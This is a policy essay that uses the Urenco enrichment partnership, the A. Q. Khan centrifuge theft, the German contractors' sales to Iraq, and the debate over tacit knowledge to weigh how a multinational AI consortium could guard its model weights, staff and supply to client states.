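None of the three projects could control chips alone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that governments, not the IAEA, run export controls. They do so partly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and an AI body would likewise depend on governments acting together. The United States has already loosened its controls on chip sales to China. The plans also differ on whether China should belong. Hausenloy and colleagues name China and the United States as possible champions of their treaty, and Forethought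 leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make it easier for China to join later. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable. If he is right, any client the consortium refused could ask Beijing for a model instead, and some states would use that option to bargain for better terms.

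## Did the technology stay inside? The theft from the Dutch programme

All three AI projects would depend on keeping models or methods from outsiders for years. Urenco's partners tried to keep their centrifuge technology secret and failed early. In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took home knowledge of centrifuge designs that later helped Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea. In the late 1980s former contractors from the German programme sold centrifuge know-how to Iraq.

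### A job in Amsterdam

Khan left Pakistan in 1961 to study in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972, with a new doctorate in metallurgy, he joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam. FDO was then the main subcontractor of Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco, according to *Key Khan network middleman convicted* by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade. Khan therefore worked for a supplier to one of Urenco's three national partners, not for Urenco itself.

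The Dutch economics ministry, which was responsible for the project's security, gave Khan's post a low secrecy rating. The domestic security service, the BVD, therefore ran a simple administrative check, which found nothing against him. This account comes from the Dutch parliament's intelligence committee, in Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979). The interior minister told the committee that Khan had studied metals for the centrifuge project but that the work had not brought him into contact with vital data.

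Khan saw more than his rating suggested. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), which draws partly on the Dutch government's own inquiry, reports that he translated German technical documents about a German centrifuge. In the autumn of 1974 he also spent two weeks translating inside the enrichment plant at Almelo. A translator needs to read a whole document, so the work gave him access beyond the limits that his post was supposed to set.

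Under the partners' rules, nationals of a fourth country could see confidential information only with the express agreement of the Joint Committee. Norman Lamont, a junior British energy minister, explained this to the House of Commons and said that nobody had asked the committee about Khan (Hansard, 1979).

### The warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, shared an employer with Khan and became suspicious of him. He later told government investigators that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The most careful account of what Veerman did next is Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a review by the Dutch interior ministry:

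- In 1975 he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. When nothing seemed to happen, he rang again. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan.
- In 1976 he told his manager he was surprised that a foreign colleague could see information for which he himself had needed a security check. He kept to general terms because the manager was on good terms with Khan.
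- In September 1976 he gave the parent company's directors a specific account, with a BVD officer present. Khan had been gone for about nine months.
- In mid-1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. According to a BVD record, a director said it would be dangerous for the company if the police got the letter, and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused to hand it over.

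FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman that October, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch ombudsman found in 1986 that the dismissal had no direct connection with what he had told the BVD. The Dutch authority for whistleblowers, which examined the case decades later, thought it plausible that his reports to the company had played a part.

In 1975 the Dutch security service, the BVD, learned that Khan was taking a special interest in parts of the centrifuge project, and Slijper mentions that he behaved suspiciously at a nuclear trade fair in Basel that October. Khan had to move to a different post within FDO. The BVD investigated him a second time but did not establish that he had obtained vital information. Shortly afterwards he went on leave to Pakistan and did not come back.

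The Dutch government did not tell its partners any of this for about four years. The Treaty of Almelo required it to report the apparent breach, and Hansard records Lamont saying that Britain had received no satisfactory explanation. Britain asked for a full report only in April 1979, after allegations had appeared in the press. Dutch officials may have been hiding an embarrassment, or they may not have understood what Khan had done. The BVD's failure to find proof in 1975 supports the second possibility, but the duty to report under the treaty did not depend on proof.

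The silence probably slowed Britain's response to Pakistan's purchases. Tam Dalyell, the Labour MP who had called the debate, thought British officials would have been quicker to recognise why Pakistan wanted inverters, which regulate the electricity supply to centrifuges, if they had known about Khan. In 1978 somebody tipped off an MP that a British firm was shipping inverters to Pakistan. Britain began controlling exports of the relevant types that November, about three years after Khan left the Netherlands. Inverters have ordinary industrial uses, so an official with no reason to connect Pakistan with centrifuges could easily have let the orders through.

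### The inquiry and the trial

A working group of Dutch civil servants reported in October 1979. Parliament's intelligence committee objected that officials were looking for other officials' mistakes, and thought the government should have appointed independent outsiders at once. The committee was not entirely independent either. Its chairman, Joop den Uyl, had been prime minister when Khan left, and another of its four members, Ruud Lubbers, had been the economics minister responsible for the project's security.

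The government sent parliament an edited version of the report on 29 February 1980. The group could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had benefited through him (Kernenergie in Nederland, *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*). In January 2005 the Dutch radio programme Argos reported that, according to the secret version, Khan had taken much more advanced technology than parliament had been told about, and that the government had known this since 1979 (announcement in Kernenergie in Nederland, 2005). The economics minister released the main text that November, with names blacked out (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2005).

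An Amsterdam court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence on 14 November 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. The charge concerned his letters from Pakistan asking for secret information, so the court never ruled on what he had taken with him. In 1985 an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not try again because, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), they saw no way to serve him a summons in Pakistan. The case file has since disappeared. Dutch archive inspectors concluded in 2005 that the court had probably destroyed it under the normal rules, but could not rule out that someone had borrowed it and never returned it.

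Lubbers later gave a different explanation for Khan's freedom. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he told Dutch radio in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in 1975 to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him. The Dutch justice minister said he had found no source confirming this. Lubbers was well placed to know, but he was recalling events from 30 years earlier in which his own ministry had a poor record. Even if he was right, the CIA's request would explain why nobody arrested Khan but not how he had got access to the designs.

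### From Pakistan to Iran, North Korea and Libya

By 1976 Khan was working at Kahuta, near Islamabad, where he built up Pakistan's enrichment plant. Even with the designs, getting a plant to work took years, because much of the skill was not on paper. He also needed parts that Pakistani industry could not make, and his time at FDO had shown him which European firms made them.

One of Khan's main suppliers was Henk Slebos, a friend from his student days in Delft. Slebos had joined another of UCN's subcontractors in 1974 and, like Khan, had business at Almelo. Slijper reports that Urenco's managers complained three times about finding Slebos where he was not supposed to be, and that his employer dismissed him in 1976. His former boss, Nico Zondag, later saw him with a suitcase containing construction drawings of centrifuge parts. Zondag warned UCN's security staff, who seemed unimpressed and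 suggested that he travel to Pakistan with Slebos and grab the suitcase himself.

Slebos later admitted supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme for almost three decades. He claimed that many of the goods were legal to sell, which is plausible because British ministers said the same about general-purpose equipment. Dutch courts convicted him of illegal exports in 1985 and again in December 2005, when they sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended. The authorities pursued the second case only after Germany and the United States asked them to in 2001.

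Pakistan based its first centrifuge model mainly on Dutch designs and its faster second model on the German machine whose documents Khan had translated. From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold the technology to others.

| Recipient | Period | What it received | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | From 1987, with more in the mid-1990s | Drawings and parts | An Iranian exile group exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002 |
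| North Korea | From the 1990s | Sample centrifuges and know-how | It showed American visitors an enrichment plant in 2010 |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | Complete machines, parts for many more, and a bomb design | It gave up its programme in December 2003 |

Libya's purchases exposed the network. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a German-owned ship, the BBC China, carrying five containers of enrichment equipment to Libya. In January 2004 the Dutch government admitted it had "indications" that Urenco's technology had reached all three countries. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following month, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him.

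Some of what the network sold came from outside Urenco. The bomb design that Libya received was Chinese, and the Carnegie Endowment dates Khan's acquisition of Chinese blueprints to the early 1980s. The centrifuge designs did the wider damage, because making enough fissile material is usually the harder part of building a bomb. Khan could also sell the same drawings to more than one customer.

### The German contractors and Iraq

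Hibbs and Rengifo write that agents of both Pakistan and Iraq stole Urenco's technology. Iraq got much of its centrifuge knowledge by paying people who already had it. Bruno Stemmler, Walter Busse and Karl-Heinz Schaab had all worked on centrifuges at MAN Technologie, a contractor to Urenco's German partner. From 1988 they advised Iraqi engineers and supplied designs, and Schaab also provided parts. Iraq had run a few test machines by the time the Gulf War of 1991 stopped the work. A German court convicted Schaab of treason in 1999.

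The designs also outlasted Iraq's centrifuge programme. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led it, buried a set of documents and parts in his garden and handed them to American officials only in 2003, after the invasion. International inspectors had spent much of the 1990s looking for such material.

The three men were Germans who had learned about centrifuges through legitimate jobs, so a rule about foreign nationals would not have stopped them. Nobody had to translate documents across a border, either. The sale came almost ten years after the partners had reviewed their security because of Khan. But both leaks began with contractors' staff, and in both cases the partners learned the extent of the damage years later.

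### What the governments changed

The Joint Committee discussed Khan on 16 June 1979 and asked Urenco to review its security. Britain reviewed its own procedures too. In September the committee concluded that the existing rules were "in principle adequate", according to a written answer in Hansard (1979). It referred some detailed improvements to security experts and decided to monitor more closely whether the three countries were applying the rules. From then on, each country's security authority was to send it regular reports.

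The committee's conclusion was partly right, though it sounds complacent. If the Dutch had followed the rule on foreign nationals, Khan's case would have come before all three governments. The system was weak because each government applied the common rules at home, and the others had no routine way of finding out when one had not. Regular reports partly corrected this, but a national authority that had missed a breach, or wanted to hide it, could still send a reassuring report. The governments never published the detailed improvements, so outsiders can't judge them.

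Later changes went further. Hibbs and Rengifo write that since at least the mid-1990s the partners have shared a data-protection system, supported by their counter-intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. In the later black-box plants, the operators also have no access to the design. No comparable theft from the partnership has become public since. That is encouraging, but the governments took four years to discuss the Khan case together, and the sale to Iraq was exposed only because of a war.

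Vetting was still a worry when the Tweede Kamer debated the affair in January 2006. Hans van Baalen, of the liberal VVD party, said that screening for sensitive posts had become less clear after the Cold War, and asked the government whether the system was now as watertight as possible.

### Did the partnership cause the leak?

Critics of joint programmes can argue that pooling gave more people access to the technology. The Dutch had German documents because the two countries were working together, and someone had to translate them. If Germany had kept its programme to itself, Khan could have taken only Dutch designs. Pakistan's second centrifuge model would have been harder to develop, and Khan would have had less to sell.

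Urenco's defenders reply that the leak came from a national contractor. In December 1979 a British MP, Ray Whitney, told the Commons that Khan had never been a Urenco employee and that the blame lay with the Dutch authorities, not with "a highly successful trinational operation" (Hansard (1979)). Defenders can also point out that none of the three governments used the partnership to acquire nuclear weapons. Britain already had them, and Germany and the Netherlands have never built any.

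Whitney was right about Khan's employer but too generous to Urenco. Khan spent two weeks inside the Almelo plant, and UCN's security staff dismissed a direct warning about Slebos. The Nuclear Monitor (2004), an anti-nuclear newsletter, reports that the Dutch inquiry found lax security at both Urenco and FDO. Still, the Netherlands had its own centrifuge programme before it joined the partnership and would have needed contractors anyway. Without the partnership, Khan could probably still have stolen Dutch designs, and the German contractors could certainly have sold German ones.

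Pooling therefore made the theft from the Netherlands more valuable and meant that the Dutch failure harmed Germany and Britain too. It also gave those governments a right to complain, and they used the Joint Committee to demand an investigation and see its findings. They could not have done this if the Dutch programme had been purely national. Britain was angry but stayed in the partnership.

Germany and the Netherlands have not built nuclear weapons, but this is weaker evidence for joint ownership, because both relied on American nuclear protection and might well have stayed without weapons anyway. Still, working together did not push either of them towards a bomb.

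The IAEA's expert group knew about Khan when it judged the multinational model favourably in 2005, since ElBaradei had appointed it four months after Khan's televised confession. The group assumed strong oversight of technology and staff, which the Dutch did not provide in the 1970s. Its verdict is reasonable as a claim about what a well-run consortium can do, but it would be too favourable as a description of Urenco's first 20 years.

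The group also expected the risk of spreading technology to grow with partners' access to the machines, but neither leak happened that way. No state is known to have obtained centrifuge designs by owning shares in an enrichment company, and even Iran, a part-owner of Eurodif, got its designs from Khan. Current and former employees of contractors leaked the technology, and suppliers then helped the buyers turn it into machines.

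The founders of an AI consortium would therefore have at least as much reason to worry about contractors, outside testers and former staff as about what member governments might do with the models. In the three-government consortium described earlier, the independent testers who need access to the weights would be in much the same position as FDO. Requiring the board to approve each tester would have the same flaw as the 1972 rule on foreign nationals, unless the other two governments could check for themselves who had been given access.

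## How far do staff and tacit knowledge carry a technology?

Khan left the Netherlands with documents and more than three years' experience working beside centrifuge engineers. A joint plant can lock up its documents, but staff take their experience with them when they leave. How much that experience matters depends on how much of the technology people can write down.

### What documents leave out

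Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who worked in Britain, observed that "we can know more than we can tell". He called what we cannot tell tacit knowledge. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since nobody learns it from a manual. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis writes that Polanyi also had a political purpose, because he feared state planning of science and no government could take possession of knowledge that existed only in scientists' skill.

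The sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge in the early 1970s by following British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using only written sources or advice from people who had not built one. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had a working laser, though such contact did not guarantee success. One electrical lead had to be short, and builders who copied a working laser kept it short, sometimes without knowing why.

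MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this to the bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Drawing on the history of weapons programmes and on designers' recollections, they concluded that much of the skill existed only in people. If design work stopped and no younger generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and a government that wanted them back would have to do much of the inventing again. They later wrote in The Independent that before Los Alamos opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised his colleague Edward Teller not to go, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

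Dennis adds the case of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, founded in 1952. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet their first two tests failed. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Livermore was trying new designs and materials rather than copying old ones. The Soviet Union did copy, using stolen American documents, and still needed four years.

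Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge rarely stops a programme but makes it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure. He also points out that the need for such knowledge can disappear. A common method of copying DNA once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but manufacturers then built the skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy.

### What Zippe remembered

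The modern centrifuge reached the West largely through the knowledge of one man, the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe. As a prisoner in the Soviet Union after the Second World War, he worked on centrifuges under the German physicist Max Steenbeck. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), their machine contained no real secret and no special materials. They had solved some engineering problems, for example by spinning the rotor on the tip of a needle, which almost eliminated friction, and by keeping the bearings loose so that the rotor settled on its centre of mass and did not shake.

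The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956 without his notes. Two years later he went to the University of Virginia, where he rebuilt the centrifuge from memory under an American government contract. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) recounts that the United States had once led the field but dropped centrifuges during the wartime bomb project. It took them up again after learning how far the Soviet Union had got.

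Zippe described his work in a public report in 1960, when the United States was already trying to restrict centrifuge technology. It had opposed a Brazilian attempt to buy centrifuges from West Germany in 1954, and in 1960 it agreed with its allies to keep the technology secret, according to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents. The Virginia group also exchanged information with Degussa, a German company, and in 1964 West Germany set up a state centrifuge company whose work later went into Urenco (Nuclear Engineering International, *Tracking the technology*). Some of what Zippe remembered therefore probably reached Pakistan through the German documents that Khan translated. Iraqi engineers used specifications from the 1960 report directly (Carrigan 2007, *Learning to build the bomb*).

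Zippe's case only partly supports the idea of tacit knowledge. It fits in that one experienced person restarted a field that American engineers had abandoned. But within two years he had written down the essentials, and decades later people who had never met him found his account useful.

### Three customers for the same machine

Pakistan, Iran and Libya all started from the centrifuge designs that Khan took, so their progress helps show how useful the drawings were without the people who developed them.

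| State | Got the designs | First results | Enrichment in a working cascade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | Enriched a little uranium in 1978 | Early 1980s | Tested nuclear weapons in 1998 |
| Iran | 1987 | Tested a few machines with uranium gas in 1999 | April 2006, with 164 machines | Had thousands of machines running within a few years |
| Libya | 1997, with complete machines | Tested a single machine in 2000 | Never | Gave up the programme in 2003 |

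Pakistan moved fastest, and it was the only one of the three to have Khan on site and a large staff of its own engineers. Iran took 19 years, partly because its early effort was small and because it suspended the work for a time under a 2003 deal with European governments. But its engineers also kept running into problems the drawings did not mention. Carrigan reports that many of their centrifuges went out of balance and, in the words of the head of Iran's atomic agency, "turned to powder". The engineers eventually traced the fault to technicians who had assembled the parts with bare hands. A trace of sweat was enough to wreck a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. They probably lost some weeks and a number of machines before they found this out.

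Libya made the most complete purchase but achieved the least with it. Montgomery reports in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan himself said the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the equipment. Motive may explain as much as skill, since Libya may have wanted the programme partly as something to trade away, whereas Pakistan was responding to India's 1974 nuclear test.

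### Kemp's argument

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former adviser at the State Department, thinks that the attention paid to stolen designs is misplaced. He argues that most states could build a simple centrifuge without stealing anything. The argument of Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, runs as follows:

1. The basic machine of the 1960s is old technology. Its design has not changed, while ordinary manufacturing has improved everywhere. Nearly every state could now make it without foreign help and without materials that export controls could catch.
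2. History bears this out. Kemp examined centrifuge work in 20 countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen, including Pakistan and Iran.
3. The American and British governments privately reached a similar conclusion long ago.
4. A small plant is very hard to detect.
5. Policies that rely on withholding technology will therefore fail in the end, and governments should work on the reasons why states want weapons.

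Sources count these programmes differently. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) says that 14 acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". These two figures measure different things, since a state could use few people and still have had help. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp spoke of 21 programmes, presumably because one country had more than one.

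Kemp found that programmes developing the simplest type of centrifuge at home took two years on average. These machines have short rotors that stay below the speed at which a spinning tube starts to bend and shake. Pakistan's first model joined several tubes end to end with flexible bellows. This gives more enrichment per machine, but the longer rotor has to survive the speeds at which it bends and shakes. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete this model.

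*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and perhaps cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

The official studies he mentions do exist. In the 1960s, analysts at Oak Ridge, the American enrichment centre, thought countries without weapons programmes could feasibly enrich uranium in a small centrifuge plant (National Security Archive, 2022). In a report, the contractor Union Carbide judged that building a small secret plant "would not be too difficult", but that a less developed country would need help from a more experienced one to do it quickly (National Security Archive, 2022). Pakistan and Iran later got such help.

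Kemp does not want to abolish controls. Jenkins reports that he accepts that they force states to develop centrifuges themselves and spend time fixing the resulting faults, and that they can keep high-performance designs out of reach. Kemp also told MIT News that knowing how to run a research and development programme is still one hard part. Libya certainly failed at this, and Iraq possibly did. Most states that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never went on to build weapons.

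### The replies to Kemp

David Albright, a physicist who tracks illicit nuclear trade, had taken the opposite view before Kemp wrote. He held in *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright 2001) that few states seeking weapons had managed without foreign equipment, materials and technology. He and Kemp were looking at different groups. Kemp's 20 countries include rich industrial ones that never wanted a bomb, whereas the governments that worry suppliers most, such as those of Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, all bought or stole a good deal. Kemp can answer that they did so because it looked quicker, not because they had to. The record can't settle this, because none of the five tried the simple machine for long without help.

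The closest evidence on this question comes from North Korea. In 2013 Kemp and the analyst Joshua Pollack reported that the country seemed able to make key centrifuge parts itself. An American institute disputed this, citing Chinese support for the programme, according to AFP's *US think tank disputes NKorea nuclear progress report* (2013). Montgomery thinks domestic production probably began by 2009. Even so, North Korea had first ordered aluminium tubes from abroad, in sizes that showed they were meant for centrifuges.

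Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, uses Kemp's figures to reach a more optimistic conclusion. He argues that the stolen plans slowed their buyers down. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, described a machine that Urenco had already dropped, and omitted the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and tolerances. Pakistan gave up a simpler design of its own to follow them. Because the customers all needed the same unusual parts, intelligence agencies could follow the orders, and by 2000 the American and British services knew that Khan was supplying Libya. Montgomery calls the net effect a success for non-proliferation.

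That goes too far. The comparison of six years with two sets Pakistan, which had little precision industry, against an average that includes some of the world's best engineering countries. Without the stolen designs, Pakistan might have taken longer than two years to develop a simple machine, and it would have needed far more of them for the same output. Pakistan also got its bomb, North Korea has used its copied centrifuges to enlarge its stockpile, and by 2021 Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent in machines descended from the ones it bought. But Montgomery is right that drawings are less useful to a thief than they appear.

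The broader record of nuclear weapons projects also suggests that technology is not the main obstacle. The political scientist Jacques Hymans calculates that every dedicated project begun before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Later projects took longer and failed more often, although the technology was older and better known. Poor management by the governments concerned or tighter controls could explain this. Kemp's emphasis on the ability to run a programme fits the first explanation.

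Some writers now expect tacit knowledge to matter less. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue against Montgomery that language models could guide less experienced staff through steps that once needed a specialist. They support this partly with a simulation in which the ability to hide a weapons programme starts at 20 on an invented scale and the ability to detect one starts at 50. The ability to hide then grows smoothly, while detection improves in jumps after each crisis. They describe the simulation as a way of organising the problem, not a forecast. A current chatbot could very likely have told the Iranians to wear gloves when assembling centrifuges, because Carrigan published that answer in 2007, but mistakes that nobody has yet written about would remain.

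### Who should work at a joint plant

Governments planning a shared plant have to weigh how well foreign engineers can monitor it against how much those engineers will learn. If all the staff come from one nation, the other members don't learn the technology, but they have to rely on inspectors and the host's word. Eurodif's staff was French and Urenco's was mixed, and each arrangement suited what the partners already knew.

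Carrigan's work on how states staff their weapons programmes suggests that, in a plant with staff from several countries, a government should worry more about foreign trainees who go home than about experts who are hired away. The mass departure of unemployed Soviet weapons scientists to hostile governments, which many people feared in the 1990s, never happened. Successful programmes have nearly always used their own nationals, and have often sent the first generation abroad to train. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, under programmes meant for peaceful purposes. One of them, J. W. de Villiers, later led the country's atomic energy board. German contractors did advise Iraq, however, and a former Soviet weapons scientist apparently taught Iranians about detonators, according to Dennis.

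Suppose that a member without centrifuge technology has 20 posts at a joint plant and fills them with new people every three years. After nine years it would have 60 people who have worked at an enrichment plant, about the size of the team Kemp describes. They would know how to run cascades, find faults and handle uranium gas safely. If the machines were sealed, they would still not know how to make one, but Kemp thinks a state could work that out in a couple of years.

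A joint plant could avoid an all-or-nothing choice by deciding job by job:

| Work | What it teaches | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the site, weighing cylinders, keeping the uranium accounts | Almost nothing about the machines | Nationals of every member |
| Watching the control room without operating it | Normal flows and pressures, and how often machines fail | Nationals of every member, for short terms |
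| Running and adjusting the cascades | How to keep a plant working | Mainly nationals of members that can already enrich |
| Assembling, repairing or designing centrifuges | Most of what a copier needs | Only nationals of members that already make them |

Foreign staff in the first two rows could detect most diversion, and a host seizing the plant would begin by expelling them. Restricting jobs by nationality creates a political problem, because a member whose citizens may count cylinders but not touch a centrifuge will see that the centre ranks its members. The suppliers' rules drew the same objection, among others. Nationality is also a crude test of whom to trust, as the sale of German designs to Iraq showed.

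Carrigan suggests that governments tell the IAEA who is going where to train, which would help with any staffing rule. The agency keeps careful accounts of uranium but has no comparable information about the people who know how to work with it.

### Researchers on the move

AI companies are much less able to keep knowledge from leaving with their staff. Most of the leading American ones are in California, where the law voids most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals for a new laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI and helped found a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI.

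Researchers move between countries as well. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, joined ByteDance in China in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent later that year. Employers have tried to slow this. Google DeepMind reportedly kept some departing staff in Britain on paid leave for up to a year, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly restricted foreign travel by some of its employees. A year's delay matters much more in AI than it would have to Urenco, whose designs stayed useful for decades.

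In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while making plans with companies in China. The files described the chips, networks and software of Google's AI data centres. They were more like a centrifuge plant's engineering manuals than a trained model, and someone building a cluster from them would still have had to work out a great deal.

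Civil cases are less clear. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused an engineer, Xuechen Li, of taking confidential material as he prepared to join OpenAI, and it then sued OpenAI too. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong, but let xAI amend it. More generally, a court can identify a copied file, but an employer can rarely prove which of its secrets a former researcher is using when she tells new colleagues that an approach is not worth trying.

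Much of the knowledge is also public, because AI researchers have long published their methods. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in a 2017 Google paper. The leading companies now publish less, and in 2025 Google DeepMind reportedly began to delay papers it considered commercially important. DeepSeek, by contrast, has described its methods in some detail.

### How fast rivals catch up

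In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. A little over four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which had broadly similar abilities. DeepSeek published the model's weights and described its training method, first at release and later in a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with public weights trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

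Four months is too short for the kind of apprenticeship Collins described, but DeepSeek did not need one. It already had a strong team and a large cluster, and once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, others knew to pursue it. Learning from OpenAI's outputs may also have helped. DeepSeek's staff did not depend much on foreign training either. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers named on its papers had never studied or worked outside China. Carrigan's pattern, in which a country sends its first generation abroad, seems to describe Chinese AI ten or fifteen years ago better than it does now.

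The laboratories that catch up quickly are experienced, read the same papers and recruit from the same pool, so none of this shows that a state without such a team could catch up in four months. A government that starts from nothing looks more like Libya, except that it could hire from a large international market, which Libya could not.

### What a thief of weights gets

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts skilled people as a separate input to AI, needed to produce the data, algorithms and computing power. It uses the transformer as an example of what skill adds, because the inventors used about as much data and computing power as other researchers already had.

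As with the DNA machine, most of the developers' skill ends up in the product, in this case the model's weights. Their choices about data, their abandoned experiments and their ability to rescue failing training runs all shape those weights. A thief with centrifuge drawings still has to make rotors to fine tolerances, balance them, learn to handle them with gloves and link hundreds of machines, whereas one with weights needs suitable chips, software to run the model and a few competent engineers. Thousands of people already run models with public weights, using free software written by others.

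A company's private model may have an unusual design that public software can't handle, so the thief would also want the program that runs it. That program is much smaller than the weights and is probably stored on the same computers. The largest models also need many linked chips to serve users at a reasonable speed. These problems would delay a capable intelligence service by weeks or months, far less than Iran's 19 years.

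Someone who steals a copy of a model still needs a large cluster and people who have trained such models before to make a better one. The copy includes neither the training data nor any record of what failed, and its value falls as rivals release new models. It can help a little in training a successor, since good models write code and can explain published methods. This is Allison and Herzog's argument applied to AI itself.

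A consortium would therefore need separate rules for weights and for people. It could guard weights as a plant guards weapons-grade material, letting very few people near them and no one in alone. Training skill is harder to confine because the team needs it to do its job. In the three-government consortium described earlier, mixed training teams would give away little, as at Urenco, because all three founders can already train advanced models. Admitting researchers from the ten client states to those teams would give these states the skill the consortium was set up to withhold. The founders could instead offer the researchers work on adapting models to local languages, or on testing models through the hosted access that clients use, but the clients would probably object to this as a lesser kind of membership.

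Mixed teams also reduce the protection that comes from encrypting the stored weights. Suppose the developer employs 300 researchers, 100 from each founder, and government C leaves and calls its people home. C cannot open the encrypted copy with its one key, but it now has 100 people who have trained the consortium's models. If C can get enough chips, they can start training a model for it.

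## Can members rely on supply? Fuel banks and the record of cut-offs

The ten client states in the three-government consortium would have to trust the founders to keep serving them. States that buy enriched uranium have faced this problem for half a century, and governments and the IAEA have built up reserves in case a supplier fails to deliver as promised.

### Three layers of supply

A fuel customer's first protection is the ordinary market. Power reactors refuel every 12 to 24 months and many owners keep a stock of fuel, so a customer that loses one supplier usually has a year or more to find another.

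The second layer consists of promises that other suppliers will step in, or that governments will let them. In 2006 Japan proposed that states report their spare capacity to the IAEA, which would match it with customers whose supply was disrupted. In 2007 Britain proposed an "enrichment bond", in which a supplier's government promises in advance to grant export licences if the IAEA certifies that the customer is meeting its obligations. Harvey points out in *From Theory to Reality*, a 2011 review, that no court could punish a government for breaking such a bond. But a government that refused a customer the IAEA had certified could be accused of acting for purely political reasons.

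The third layer is a physical stock of low-enriched uranium. Three exist, alongside the British-led scheme:

| Arrangement | What it offers | Where | Who decides | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank | Up to 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, about one full load for a large reactor | Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan | IAEA director general | 2019 |
| Russian reserve | 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, about two full loads | Angarsk, Russia | IAEA director general | 2010 |
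| American Assured Fuel Supply | About 230 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about six refuellings | United States | US government | 2011 |
| British-led assurance | Export licences promised in advance | Supplier states | IAEA director general certifies, supplier's government issues the licence | 2011 |

The number of reactor loads is approximate, because reactors differ and about a third of the weight of uranium hexafluoride is fluorine. The Department of Energy made the American stock by diluting surplus weapons uranium to reactor grade. This stock offers the least reassurance to a state that fears Washington, because the US government owns the uranium and decides who gets it. Under the Russian scheme the IAEA decides, but the uranium is in Russia, which would still have to hand it over.

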